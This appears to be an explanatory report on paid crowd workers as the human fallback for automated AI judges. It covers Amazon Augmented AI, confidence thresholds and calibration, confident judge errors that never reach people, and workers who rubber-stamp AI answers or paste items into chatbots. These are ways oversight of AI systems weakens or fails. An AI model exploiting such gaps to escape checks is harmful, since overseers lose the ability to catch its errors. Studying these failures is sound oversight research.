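# How reliable paid crowds are as the human fallback in AI oversight

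## What the human fallback layer is

A human fallback layer is the group of people who decide the cases that an automated system does not settle. In AI oversight, that system is usually itself an AI model, called an *automated judge*, which labels, scores or approves items. It might flag indecent photographs, or check another AI model's replies for ones that break a safety rule. The judge's answer is used when it is confident, and the remaining items go to a person. That person is often a *crowd worker*, someone paid by the task or by the hour through an online platform or a labelling company, usually without specialist training.

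Companies use people only as a fallback mainly to save money. Having people judge every item is slow and expensive, but letting the model decide everything leaves its mistakes uncorrected. The fallback makes sense only if workers use their own judgment. A worker who repeats the AI's answer without checking it leaves the label unchanged and adds a record that a human approved it.

### From the item to the label

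Amazon Augmented AI is a good example because Amazon documents every step. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells it as a ready-made way to add human review to a model. It connects directly to Rekognition, an AWS model that labels images, and Textract, an AWS model that reads text from scanned documents. Customers can also connect their own models.

The judge gives each item a label and a confidence score, which should reflect how likely the label is to be right. The customer picks a *confidence threshold*, and any item that scores below it goes to a person, a step called *escalation*. *Coverage* is the share of items that the judge settles alone, so a judge that settles 9,200 of 10,000 items has 92% coverage and leaves 800 to the fallback layer. A pipeline can also choose items for review on grounds other than confidence. AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI features*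 describes random sampling, which sends a share of predictions to reviewers so that the customer can audit the model.

The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. AWS's launch announcement, *Amazon A2I is now generally available*, gives the example of a customer who might require 99% confidence for Social Security numbers but accept less for minor fields.

A sample record in AWS's *Amazon A2I Output Data* shows one escalation. Rekognition labelled a picture "Suggestive" with a confidence of 96.7 out of 100, and the picture went to a person because the customer's rule required review of that label at any confidence below 98. "Uncertain" in these pipelines means below a threshold the customer chose, even if most people would consider the score high. Cases below the threshold can include some that any adult could judge easily and some on which experts would disagree. Another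 rule in the same record would also have sent the picture to a person if Rekognition had been *more* than 98% confident that it showed women's swimwear or underwear, so customers can also request human review of high-confidence labels.

The service then puts the item on a worker's screen, with instructions and the tools for answering. AWS's *Core Components of Amazon A2I* explains that the customer chooses how many workers see each item. When the workers finish, the service stores their answers beside the model's original output, with an ID for each worker.

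When several workers label the same item, their answers have to be combined into one label. The simplest rule is a *majority vote*, which takes the answer most workers gave. AWS's *Annotation consolidation function creation* lists it among the most common methods. A more complex rule estimates how accurate each worker is and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. Ground Truth, a related AWS service for labelling whole datasets, does this automatically for text and image categories, and AWS's *Annotation consolidation* gives its default as three workers per item. Augmented AI has no such step, according to AWS's *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce*. It returns a list of answers, so a customer who asks for three reviewers without writing a rule for disagreements will sometimes get conflicting answers without a single label.

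A little arithmetic shows what voting can and cannot do. Suppose the question is yes or no, each of three workers is right with probability $p$, and their mistakes have nothing to do with one another. The majority is then right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.8$ this comes to about 0.90, so voting helps. With $p = 0.4$, which is possible on cases that mislead most people in the same direction, it is about 0.35, so the vote is worse than a single worker. If all three workers take their answer from the same source, the formula no longer applies, and the majority is right as often as that source is.

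The final label has three common uses. It can determine whether the picture stays up or comes down. It can become training data, and AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* suggests using the reviewed output to train the same model whose low-confidence predictions went to review. It can also go into a benchmark, a set of items with accepted answers that developers use to score their models. If a worker returns a wrong AI answer unchanged, the damage depends on the use. A wrong decision affects one picture. Wrong training data reinforces the model's own mistake, which now counts as human-reviewed, and a wrong benchmark answer lowers the score of every model that gets the item right.

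### Who does the work

AWS let Augmented AI customers choose among three workforces: their own staff, an outside vendor, or Mechanical Turk, Amazon's open marketplace for small tasks. The choice depended largely on how sensitive the data was. According to AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI FAQs*, vendors must pass a yearly security audit, bind their employees with non-disclosure agreements and stop them from copying customers' files. AWS says it also screens vendors for the quality of their reviews, but the detailed requirements concern security, so customers learn little from them about how well a vendor's reviewers judge.

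Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, was the largest and loosest of the three. Customers, called requesters, posted tasks with a price for each, and approved workers picked them up. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recalls that the work included surveys, data collection, AI training and content moderation. Workers typically earned a few cents a task, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*. AWS said the crowd had more than 500,000 independent contractors around the world and told customers not to send it personal or confidential information. Augmented AI's records identified Mechanical Turk reviewers only by an ID, whereas for reviewers on the customer's own staff they include details that can be traced to a named person.

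Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026. Augmented AI still runs, with vendors or the customer's own staff as reviewers. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) state that the closure "also applies" to Augmented AI and Ground Truth, meaning that customers can no longer select Mechanical Turk workers in those two services. AWS separately stopped taking new customers for Augmented AI on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features for it. Much of the published research on crowd work comes from Mechanical Turk, so much of the evidence about fallback layers describes a marketplace that no longer exists, though many of its workers have presumably moved to other platforms.

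In These Times' *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, by Krista Pawloski, who began working on Mechanical Turk in 2008, names Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific as the competitors that had been taking Mechanical Turk's market share. They include open crowds, which let a very large pool of people sign up and take whatever tasks are available, and firms that supply vetted contractors, which choose people for their credentials and place them on projects. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) counts Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the contractor firms and reports rates of $150 an hour or more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for attorneys.

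Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. Its vetting begins with an on-camera interview by an AI, after which a recruit signs a contract, goes through a background check and installs monitoring software. These details come from 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, which follows a former content marketer under the pseudonym Katya. One of her assignments was to grade chatbot conversations on tone and on how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. In its offer, Mercor asked her to join an onboarding call 45 minutes after signing, on a Sunday evening. Mercor knew more about her identity and work history than a Mechanical Turk requester ever knew about a worker, but a background check doesn't show whether she was the right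 person to grade English practice in Malaysia.

Most of the reported work at these firms is writing and grading training data, and there is less reporting on how well their contractors handle a live queue of escalated cases.

### When a person's answer counts as oversight

A worker in the pipeline provides oversight only if they can judge the case, they judge it independently, and their judgment can change the outcome.

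Research on human oversight has produced a similar list. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out what an overseer needs and compares it with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) restates these needs as four requirements: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over oneself (which a tired or drunk overseer lacks) and the motivation to do the job well.

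Knowledge is the hardest of these to buy by the task, and some of the usual quality controls test for it better than others. An *attention check*, such as an instruction to tick the third box, only shows whether a worker is reading. A *gold question* is a real task item with a known answer, which the customer mixes in with the rest. It comes closer to testing judgment, provided it is as hard as the escalated items. On an open platform, an *automated respondent*, which is software, may also complete the tasks in place of a person, leaving no human judgment to test.

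Independence is not listed by name among the four requirements, but a fallback layer depends on it more than most forms of oversight do. An *independent judgment* is one the worker reached without seeing or copying the AI's answer. The item is in the queue because the pipeline did not trust the judge's answer enough to use it. A worker who copies that answer and submits it under their own ID defeats the purpose of the fallback, and even well-informed, well-meaning workers can do this.

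Article 14 also requires that an overseer be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. In a crowd pipeline, routine design choices can weaken this power. A worker who spots an error that two colleagues miss will be outvoted. For documents, AWS's *Create Custom Worker Task Templates* lists a required setting that stops workers from editing the pre-filled field names, although they can add new ones. In image moderation, Augmented AI's output file lists only positive responses, so it omits the response of a worker who finds nothing objectionable and selects "No content". The customer's software has to treat that missing response as a reversal of the AI's label, and will miss the reversal if it looks only for positive answers.

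### How the AI's answer gets back in

An AI's judgment can get back into a human review in two ways. The pipeline's builder controls one of them, the worker's screen. AWS's template instructions show how to prefill the form with text that Textract found, or to list Rekognition's labels for the worker to review. This saves time, since fixing one wrong digit is much quicker than typing out a whole form. But the worker then sees the AI's answer before forming a view, which can lead to *anchoring*, where a first suggestion pulls a later judgment towards it, or *rubber-stamping*, where the reviewer approves the AI's answer whether or not it is right.

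In the other route, *undisclosed AI use*, a worker bypasses the pipeline by pasting the item into a chatbot in another window and submitting its answer. The builder can remove a suggestion from the task screen but can't stop the worker from using a chatbot, and the records are little help in detecting it. One of AWS's sample entries records 40.5 seconds of active work, which is enough time either to look at a picture and think about it or to paste it into a chatbot. If the chatbot runs on a different model from the judge, it may make different mistakes, and the label may even improve, but the customer has paid for human judgment and received a second AI opinion.

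Both routes produce a human answer that matches the AI's, and so does honest agreement. We therefore can't determine whether the fallback layer works by counting how often reviewers agree with the judge. We need cases where the right answer is known, such as *seeded errors*, which are known AI mistakes that the customer places in the review queue to see whether anyone catches them. The *correction rate* is the share of the AI's wrong answers that reviewers change to right ones, and the *false override rate* is the share of its right answers that they change to wrong ones. The correction rate means little without the false override rate, because on yes-or-no questions a reviewer who reversed every answer without reading it would have a perfect correction rate.

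## Choosing which cases go to people

Workers can correct only the mistakes that reach them, so the method of choosing cases limits how much the human fallback can help. Most pipelines escalate cases where the AI judge has low confidence, which works only to the extent that the judge is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. When a judge has to answer "A" or "B", the probability it gave to its answer can serve as the confidence score. Some providers hide these probabilities, but the builder can instead prompt the model for a numerical confidence rating.

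Both kinds of score, the model's probabilities and its stated confidence, tend to run too high. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4-turbo predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. It was right about 72% of the time, but with either kind of score its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average. The scores also separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. A randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 64% of the time with probabilities and 55% of the time with stated confidence, where chance would give 50%. This second weakness matters more for routing, because a builder can make up for inflated scores by raising the threshold, but no threshold helps if mistakes score as high as correct answers.

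Another approach is to ask several times and see whether the answer changes. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *CoAnnotating*, gave ChatGPT each text with seven differently worded prompts and measured the spread of its answers as entropy,

$$H = -\sum_y p_y \ln p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the share of the seven answers that chose label $y$. Seven identical answers give 0, and a split of four to three gives about 0.68. The rewording turned out to be essential: when they repeated a single prompt word for word, ChatGPT gave the same label every time for most texts, so the repeats revealed little. Stated confidence did badly here too. On pairs of news sentences that might or might not be paraphrases, the items with higher stated confidence matched the human labels *less* often.

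Jung and colleagues combined probabilities with repetition in a method they call *simulated annotators*. Each prompt contains a few past choices by one human annotator, and the judge predicts what that person would choose next. The method repeats this with examples from several annotators and averages the probabilities:

$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, E_j),$$

where $E_j$ is the set of examples from annotator $j$. If five runs give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.62. On the chatbot comparisons this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 points to about 10, and a right answer now outscored a wrong one 72% of the time. The name is a little generous, though. In a control test, Jung and colleagues kept the examples but replaced the annotators' choices with coin flips, and the gap still fell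 to about 11 points. Most of the improvement seems to come from varying the prompt, and rather little from imitating particular people.

### Setting the threshold

A judge's score of 0.9 may correspond to an accuracy of 70%, so the builder needs a *calibration set*, a sample of the pipeline's own items that people have already labelled. The builder runs the judge on this sample and, for each possible threshold, checks how often the judge matches the human labels on items that score above it.

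The simplest rule is to take the lowest threshold at which the judge meets the target on the sample. A sample can be lucky, so *Trust or Escalate* adds a safety margin. Suppose the builder will accept 10% disagreement with the human labels. The procedure starts from a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and lowers it step by step. At each step it computes the highest true disagreement rate that is still plausible given the sample, and it stops before that figure passes 10%. If 200 items score above a threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them, the observed rate is 6% and the plausible maximum, at 90% confidence, is just under 9%, so the threshold passes. For the final threshold $\hat\lambda$ and the accepted disagreement rate $\alpha$, the guarantee is

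$$P(\text{judge matches the human label} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \hat\lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the calibration sample was misleading. In the main experiments, the sample had 500 items and $\delta$ was 0.1.

The safety margin makes a big difference. Jung and colleagues repeated an experiment on summaries of online posts with 1,000 random splits of the data, aiming for 90% agreement. Treating GPT-4-turbo's score as a true probability met the target in 42% of the runs, and picking the threshold from the observed rate alone met it in about 48%. The full procedure, which includes the margin, met it in 91%. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with newer models. It pairs JEV, a very cheap judge, with GPT-6, which takes the cases where JEV is unsure. With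 about 100 labelled items, choosing the threshold with a safety margin cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

The guarantee requires later items to resemble the calibration set, although it held under one realistic change, when Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others. The procedure also assumes that people disagree with the judge less often as its confidence rises. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out that this assumption can fail, and train a separate model to rank the judge's answers by how likely people are to agree with them. *SCOPE* (2026) keeps the user-set error rate but corrects the confidence score for the judge's preference bias.

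### What the guarantee leaves out

Every increase in the target costs coverage, as the results of *Trust or Escalate* show.

| Task | Target agreement | Coverage | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of online posts | 90% | 55.7% | 44.3% |
| Chatbot answers (ChatArena) | 85% | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| Chatbot answers (ChatArena) | 80% | 79.1% | 20.9% |
| Chatbot answers (Auto-J, which allows ties) | 80% | 42.6% | 57.4% |

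The "escalate" in the title means passing an item to a stronger model. Each item goes first to Mistral-7B, a small model, then to GPT-3.5 if Mistral-7B's confidence is too low, and then to GPT-4-turbo if GPT-3.5's is too. If none of them can settle an item, it gets no label. People provide the calibration labels but don't review the unlabelled items, so the experiments measure how many cases would be left for a human fallback (4,430 of every 10,000 for the summaries) but not how well it would handle them.

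The guarantee also covers agreement with people rather than correctness. One of the paper's examples asks who "Nicola Tesla" is. One chatbot answered "A great electrical engineer". The other wrote a paragraph that called Tesla "she" and credited the inventor with discovering alternating current. The human annotators unanimously preferred the paragraph, the judge agreed, and the pair counts as a success. That is defensible when the aim is to measure what people like. On a factual or safety question, however, a mistake that the judge shares with the people who labelled the calibration set also counts as agreement, which makes it easier for a low threshold to pass.

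### Dividing the work between models and people

In *CoAnnotating*, Li, Shi and colleagues sent people the texts on which ChatGPT's answers varied most, measured by entropy, and used ChatGPT's labels for the rest. They then trained the same small classifier on each mixture of labels and scored it out of 100 on new texts. On news topics, the classifier scored 88.2 both with human labels alone and with ChatGPT supplying the 40% of labels it was most consistent about. When that 40% was chosen at random, the score fell to 85.8. On subtler tasks, the score fell even when ChatGPT supplied only the 20% of labels it was most consistent about. It dropped from 60.2 to 58.2 on tweets about abortion, and from 71.3 to 66.5 on spotting conversations that were about to turn hostile. These tasks look more like content moderation than sorting news does. The ChatGPT of 2023 was far weaker than today's judges,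 so the exact percentages are more out of date than the overall pattern.

Chatbots are often trained on preference labels, which record which of two answers people like better, and several groups have tried to get these labels with less human work. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label a whole dataset and trained a reward model, which scores answers, on those labels. They then looked for labels that the reward model could not reproduce despite having trained on them, replaced a batch of these with human labels, and repeated the cycle. With human labels on 6% of a set of chatbot conversations, accuracy on new pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. Human labels on randomly chosen items raised accuracy about one-sixteenth as much per label.

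RLTHF can catch some mistakes that a confidence threshold would miss, because it looks for labels that don't fit the general pattern, regardless of GPT-4o's confidence in them. But the reward model learns that pattern from GPT-4o's labels, so a mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently will look normal. The pipeline also flips the most strongly contradicted labels automatically instead of sending them to people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that reduces the human role further. People verify labels in the first stage, and reward models select the data in the second, much larger stage without further human supervision.

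These experiments provide little evidence about how a live crowd would perform, because their human labels also serve as the answer key. In *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, Tavakoli and Zamani (2025) had four models rate the multiple-choice questions that search engines show when a query is ambiguous. Their pipeline escalated an item if the models' average confidence was low or their confidence scores varied too much. Each escalated item received the stored majority vote of three Mechanical Turk workers rather than a new review, and that vote was by definition the correct answer. The pipeline reduced human work by 24–45%. On one rating task, its agreement with the crowd was 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.33 for the best single model, but 55% of its final labels on that task came straight from the answer key.

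*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) brings routing closer to how companies use it. The researchers, mostly at the content-safety company Zefr, trained a router for content moderation that combines the model's probabilities, its stated confidence and two special answers, one for missing evidence and one for an unclear rule. The distinction is useful because an unclear rule should go to whoever writes the policy, since another reviewer would only have to guess at it. With gpt-4o-mini as the judge, the router escalated 148 items from one test set, compared with 331 for the best single confidence measure, and the reported cost fell from $132 to $38.

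The cost figures are somewhat doubtful. Bachar and colleagues assume that reviewers catch every mistake sent to them. Their formula also counts the savings from each caught mistake twice, by leaving its cost out of the total and then subtracting that cost as well. In that test, a missed mistake cost about 85 cents and a review cost about 64% as much, so the 148 reviews alone should come to about $80. The lower number of escalations is more reliable than the dollar savings.

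Other 2026 designs put more automation between the first judge and the person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge that is uncertain searches the web and tries again, and only the cases that remain uncertain go to human review. JEV passes its uncertain cases to GPT-6, which received 25% of pairs on a general preference benchmark but 74% on two new sets of harder questions about correctness. A builder who sizes a human team from an easy benchmark could therefore get about three times as many cases as expected.

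### Confident errors never reach a person

If cases go to workers only when the judge's confidence falls below a threshold, workers never see its confident mistakes. Li, Miao and colleagues give some of the best recent figures on how common these are. JEV was right on 94.7% of the 3,744 items where its confidence was at least 0.9, which leaves about 200 mistakes. Of its errors on preference questions, 12–21% had confidence that high. For GPT-6, which is more accurate overall, the share was 25–41%. Part of the difference may come from how the scores are produced, since JEV returns probabilities directly and GPT-6 had to state its own. Still, a more accurate judge can make fewer mistakes overall while a larger share of them goes unchecked.

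Confident errors are also more common in some kinds of cases than others. JEV's confidence was less reliable when the wrong answer was the more elaborately written one. On natural prose with no reference text for comparison, every language-model judge in the study had high confidence but did little better than chance. A pipeline for that kind of text could therefore have high coverage with accuracy barely above chance.

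Adding another model doesn't necessarily help. Li, Miao and colleagues cite a comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three other low-priced judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. People can find such errors by reviewing a random sample of the accepted cases, as a later section explains, but this review is separate from the escalation queue and needs its own budget.

### An example with 10,000 items

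Suppose a judge handles 10,000 items. It keeps 8,000, on which it is 95% accurate, and escalates 2,000, on which it would be right 60% of the time. Without people, it would make 400 errors on the items it keeps and 800 on the rest, or 1,200 in total. With people, the total depends on how accurate the crowd's final labels are on the escalated items.

| Crowd accuracy on escalated items | Errors among escalated items | Confident errors | Total errors |
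|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 60% | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 70% | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 300 | 400 | 700 |

Even a perfect crowd would leave 400 errors. A crowd that is 60% accurate leaves as many errors as having no reviewers, and workers who copy the judge's answer on every item will score exactly 60%.

The relevant figure is the crowd's accuracy on the escalated items, which is likely to be lower than on the whole workload. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments on each of 600 pairs of chatbot answers and compared the pairs their model judges settled with those they left undecided. On average, 9.8% of annotators disagreed with the majority on settled pairs and 18.5% on undecided pairs. This suggests that cases that are difficult for models are often difficult for people too. However, these percentages measure disagreement rather than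 error, and some of the undecided pairs may be matters of taste with no right answer.

Some escalated cases are easy for people. In *CoAnnotating*, ChatGPT had to label questions by the kind of thing they ask about, and it was unsure about one on what the "A&W" in the root beer brand stands for. It chose "entity", but the right label was "abbreviation", which most people would see at once. Better AI judges will settle more cases like this without human help, and a judge that searches the web first will also settle some that a worker could have looked up. The cases left for people will be fewer and, on average, harder.

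So a crowd's average accuracy can mislead the builder. For example, a crowd might be right on 70% of the 2,000 items the judge escalates, when it would have been right on 88.75% of the 8,000 the judge keeps, for an average of 85% over all 10,000. A builder who tests this crowd on a random sample will see 85% and expect 700 errors in the final labels, but the pipeline will produce 1,000. The next section covers crowd accuracy on difficult cases.

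The example also shows that escalating more items can increase errors. Suppose the builder raises the threshold and sends another 1,000 items to the crowd. If the judge is 90% accurate on those items and the crowd is 85% accurate, errors rise from 100 to 150. Leaving aside the cost of review, the best threshold is the point where the judge's accuracy drops to the crowd's, and the builder has to measure both on the same items to find it.

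### When the queue outgrows the reviewers

In practice, the threshold often depends on how many people are available. With three workers per item, the 2,000 escalated cases need 6,000 judgments. At 40.5 seconds each, the working time in the AWS sample record described earlier, the judgments take 67.5 hours. If the AI systems produce ten times as much output the following month, the same threshold requires 675 hours.

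A company that can't hire that fast can ask fewer workers about each item, push them to work faster, or lower the threshold. Lowering the threshold shrinks the queue and raises coverage, but it also lets more of the judge's errors through without review. Suppose the judge now keeps 9,000 of the original 10,000 items and is 75% accurate on the extra 1,000. The number of unreviewed errors then rises by 250, from 400 to 650.

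In *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, Lin and Zhang (2026) study the reviewer shortage with a mathematical model of queues. Unlike in a fallback layer, a person must approve every output before release. An automated judge can screen outputs first and send the ones it rejects back to the AI system that produced them. When reviewers are scarce, in the model it is best to screen as much as possible, since every bad output the judge stops saves a person's time. When the AI systems are the bottleneck, screening can reduce total output, because the judge also rejects good work and repairs take capacity away from new tasks. It can then be best to leave the judge partly idle. With plenty of reviewers, the best policy is to skip screening altogether.

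A strict judge rejects a lot of good work but lets few bad outputs through, so it is most valuable when human attention is scarce. A lenient judge causes less rework, so it works better when the producing systems are overloaded. Lin and Zhang measure success by throughput, the rate at which outputs pass human review. That measure alone would give a manager no reason to prefer a careful reviewer to one who approves everything quickly.

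## How well crowds judge hard cases

The result of the 10,000-item example depended on how accurately the crowd judged escalated cases, which a builder seldom knows in advance. Inattention, tiredness, fraud and copied AI answers can all lower that accuracy. Even a careful and honest worker may be unable to settle a case that an AI could not, and asking several such workers helps only under certain conditions.

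### What pooling can do

The best-known evidence in favour of crowds comes from an early Mechanical Turk study, *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008). Snow, O'Connor and colleagues hired workers for five language tasks that experts had already labelled, and collected ten answers for each item. In one task, workers rated how strongly a news headline expressed each of six emotions, from 0 to 100. A single worker's ratings had an average correlation of 0.42 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.58 for another expert, where 1 would be a perfect match. Averaging four workers' ratings raised the correlation to 0.59. Matching an expert took two workers for anger and nine for surprise, while even ten workers fell short for fear.

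Three of the other tasks had definite answers, and the researchers took the workers' majority vote as the crowd's answer. With ten workers per item, the vote was right about 90% of the time on whether one sentence follows from another. Experts agree with each other on this 91–96% of the time. The vote was right 94% of the time on which of two events happened first. The third task asked whether "president" meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. The vote matched the experts' answer on all but one of 177 items. On that item, the workers voted nine to one against the experts' answer, which turned out to be wrong.

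Snow and colleagues chose tasks that they expected non-experts to find natural and easy to learn. Almost anyone who reads the news in English knows what a president is, so a worker who gets the question wrong has probably made a careless mistake, and ten people rarely make one on the same item. Averaging their answers removes such random mistakes, but it can't supply knowledge that most of the group lacks. AI judges now answer most questions of this kind, so few of these questions would reach the human fallback.

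### Majority votes and shared mistakes

The earlier formula for a majority vote, which assumes that workers' mistakes are unrelated, becomes this for five workers who are each right with probability $p$:

$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2.$$

The three terms are the chances that all five workers are right, that exactly four are, and that exactly three are. If each worker is right 70% of the time, the vote is right about 84% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the vote is right about 41% of the time, and adding workers lowers that figure further.

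A builder who measures an average accuracy of 70% can't count on a vote to reach 84%, though, because workers tend to make mistakes on the same items. For example, half the items in a queue might be ordinary, while the other half contain something that misleads most people.

| Items | One worker | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 99.9% |
| Misleading | 45% | 41% |
| Whole queue | 70% | 70% |

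Here the builder pays for five answers, but their vote is only as accurate as a single answer. With a very large crowd, the vote would be right on nearly every ordinary item and wrong on nearly every misleading one, so its overall accuracy would fall towards 50%.

A narrow majority gives some warning that the crowd may be wrong. In this example the workers split three to two on 61% of the misleading items but only 2% of the ordinary ones, so the builder could send close votes to someone better qualified. Close votes are less useful as a warning when nearly everyone gets an item wrong. If each worker has a 10% chance of being right, all five will agree on the wrong answer 59% of the time. The annotators who unanimously preferred the wrong paragraph about Nikola Tesla are a real example.

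### Crowds against models and experts

In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers the same written instructions for labelling 6,183 tweets and news articles. The questions included whether a tweet was about content moderation and whether it supported repealing an American internet law. Political science students trained by the researchers supplied the answer key. ChatGPT was more accurate than the workers on most tasks, by about 25 percentage points on average. Two workers gave the same label to a text 56% of the time, compared with 79% for two of the students.

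ChatGPT's lead also tended to be larger on tasks where the students agreed with each other less, which is discouraging for a fallback layer meant for difficult cases. However, the comparison put crowds at a disadvantage because only two workers labelled each text and the researchers scored them individually instead of pooling their answers. The researchers also measured accuracy only on texts where both students chose the same label, which left out many of the debatable ones.

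*If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gave the crowd a better chance of doing well. In the study, 415 workers sorted 3,177 sentence fragments from the abstracts of 200 biomedical papers into background, purpose, method, finding or other. Workers first had to pass a qualification task, and the researchers checked a sample of the work after each batch and barred people who did badly. They tested two versions of the task screen, with 20 workers labelling each fragment on each version. A biomedical expert who had helped to design the labels provided the answer key. The crowd figures below come from the better screen and exclude the barred workers.

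| Source of the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowd, majority vote | 49.0% |
| Crowd, best method of combining answers | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 | 83.6% |
| Doctoral student in informatics | 85.9% |
| GPT-4 and crowd combined, best method | 87.5% |

The crowd cost $4,508 and GPT-4 cost $122, but adding the crowd's answers to GPT-4's corrected about 120 more labels than it made wrong. The best crowd method identified 85% of findings, compared with 78% for GPT-4. A human fallback can therefore help even if its workers are less accurate overall than the AI judge, provided they are right on the items the judge gets wrong.

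This success was hard to reproduce even within the study. The researchers tried eight ways of combining answers on each of the two screens. Of the 16 combinations, 14 were less accurate than GPT-4 alone, and the researchers needed the expert's answers to identify the two that were better. A builder without those answers could easily choose one of the 14. The study also measured accuracy on all fragments rather than just those where GPT-4 was unsure, so it gives no direct figure for accuracy on an escalation queue.

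### Weighting workers by reliability

The gap between 49.0% and 81.5% in the table comes entirely from how the researchers combined the same answers. Most workers were right only 20–30% of the time, and random guessing among five labels would give 20%. A majority vote gives these workers the same weight as the few good ones. The method that reached 81.5% was a version of one Dawid and Skene published in 1979, and it estimates each worker's reliability without an answer key.

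It starts with provisional labels, such as those from a majority vote. It then scores each worker against those labels and recalculates the labels, giving more weight to workers who scored well. The new labels produce new scores for the workers, and the process repeats until the labels settle. In the simplest version for a yes-or-no question, a worker with estimated accuracy $a$ gets a vote of weight

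$$\log\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

A worker who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. One 90% worker therefore outvotes five 60% workers. Someone who is right half the time gets no weight, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

The original Dawid–Skene method estimates a table of each worker's habits, such as how often they label a method as a purpose. A simpler "one-coin" version estimates only each worker's overall accuracy. In He and colleagues' study, the one-coin version reached 81.5% and the original 63.7%, probably because there was too little data to estimate so many habits well.

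The one-coin method's accuracy dropped from 81.5% to 51.7% when the researchers put back the answers of the workers they had barred. On the plainer of the two task screens, it reached only 67.1% even without those workers. Another method, MACE, which estimates how likely each worker is to be answering carelessly, was more stable, scoring about 80% on the better screen with or without the barred workers. The choice of formula therefore made a large difference, but the best formula still needed someone to check the workers.

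All these weights rest on the assumption that workers who agree reached their answers separately. Suppose three workers out of five judge chatbot answers by how polished they sound, while the other two check the facts. Whenever a polished answer is false, the three outvote the two. The method provisionally treats the majority answer as correct, so it gives the three a high score and marks the fact-checkers down on the items they got right. Their votes then count for even less in the next round. Weighting can help an accurate minority prevail when the other workers answer at random, but it may reduce that minority's influence when the others share a mistake.

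Estimating the weights from items with known answers avoids this loop. Snow and colleagues did so with a small set of expert labels, and gained about 4 points of accuracy over a plain vote on the sentence task and 3.4 on the ordering of events. They also cite a review of medical diagnosis research that warned against estimating error rates without any trusted answers. But the items with known answers have to include some that mislead people. If every test item is easy, the three workers fooled by polish will look as reliable as the two who check.

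A worker's weight is also an average over many items, so someone who is excellent on routine cases keeps a strong vote on a case they know nothing about. Some methods also estimate each item's difficulty. One, GLAD, reached 69.2% in the 2024 study, well below the one-coin version. The researchers suspected that items within a labelling batch are usually about equally hard, so estimating workers' reliability matters more. Difficulty may vary more in an escalation queue, which can contain both trivial questions that happened to confuse the judge and questions that need a specialist.

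### Wrong answers that read well

Chatbots write fluently even when they are wrong, so their mistakes are harder to spot than clumsy human ones. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a finding that Mechanical Turk workers judged generated text more by its form than by its content. It also reports a recommendation that experts assess qualities such as usefulness, which crowd workers find very hard to judge.

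*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared crowd workers with three English teachers. Both groups rated 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model whose stories quickly drifted from the prompt. On a five-point scale for relevance to the prompt, the teachers gave the human stories an average of 3.82 and GPT-2's stories 2.54. The workers gave GPT-2's stories an average of 3.44. Three other groups of workers gave the human stories averages between 3.46 and 3.71. The lowest of these, from one day's ratings, was almost the same as the workers' average for GPT-2's stories.

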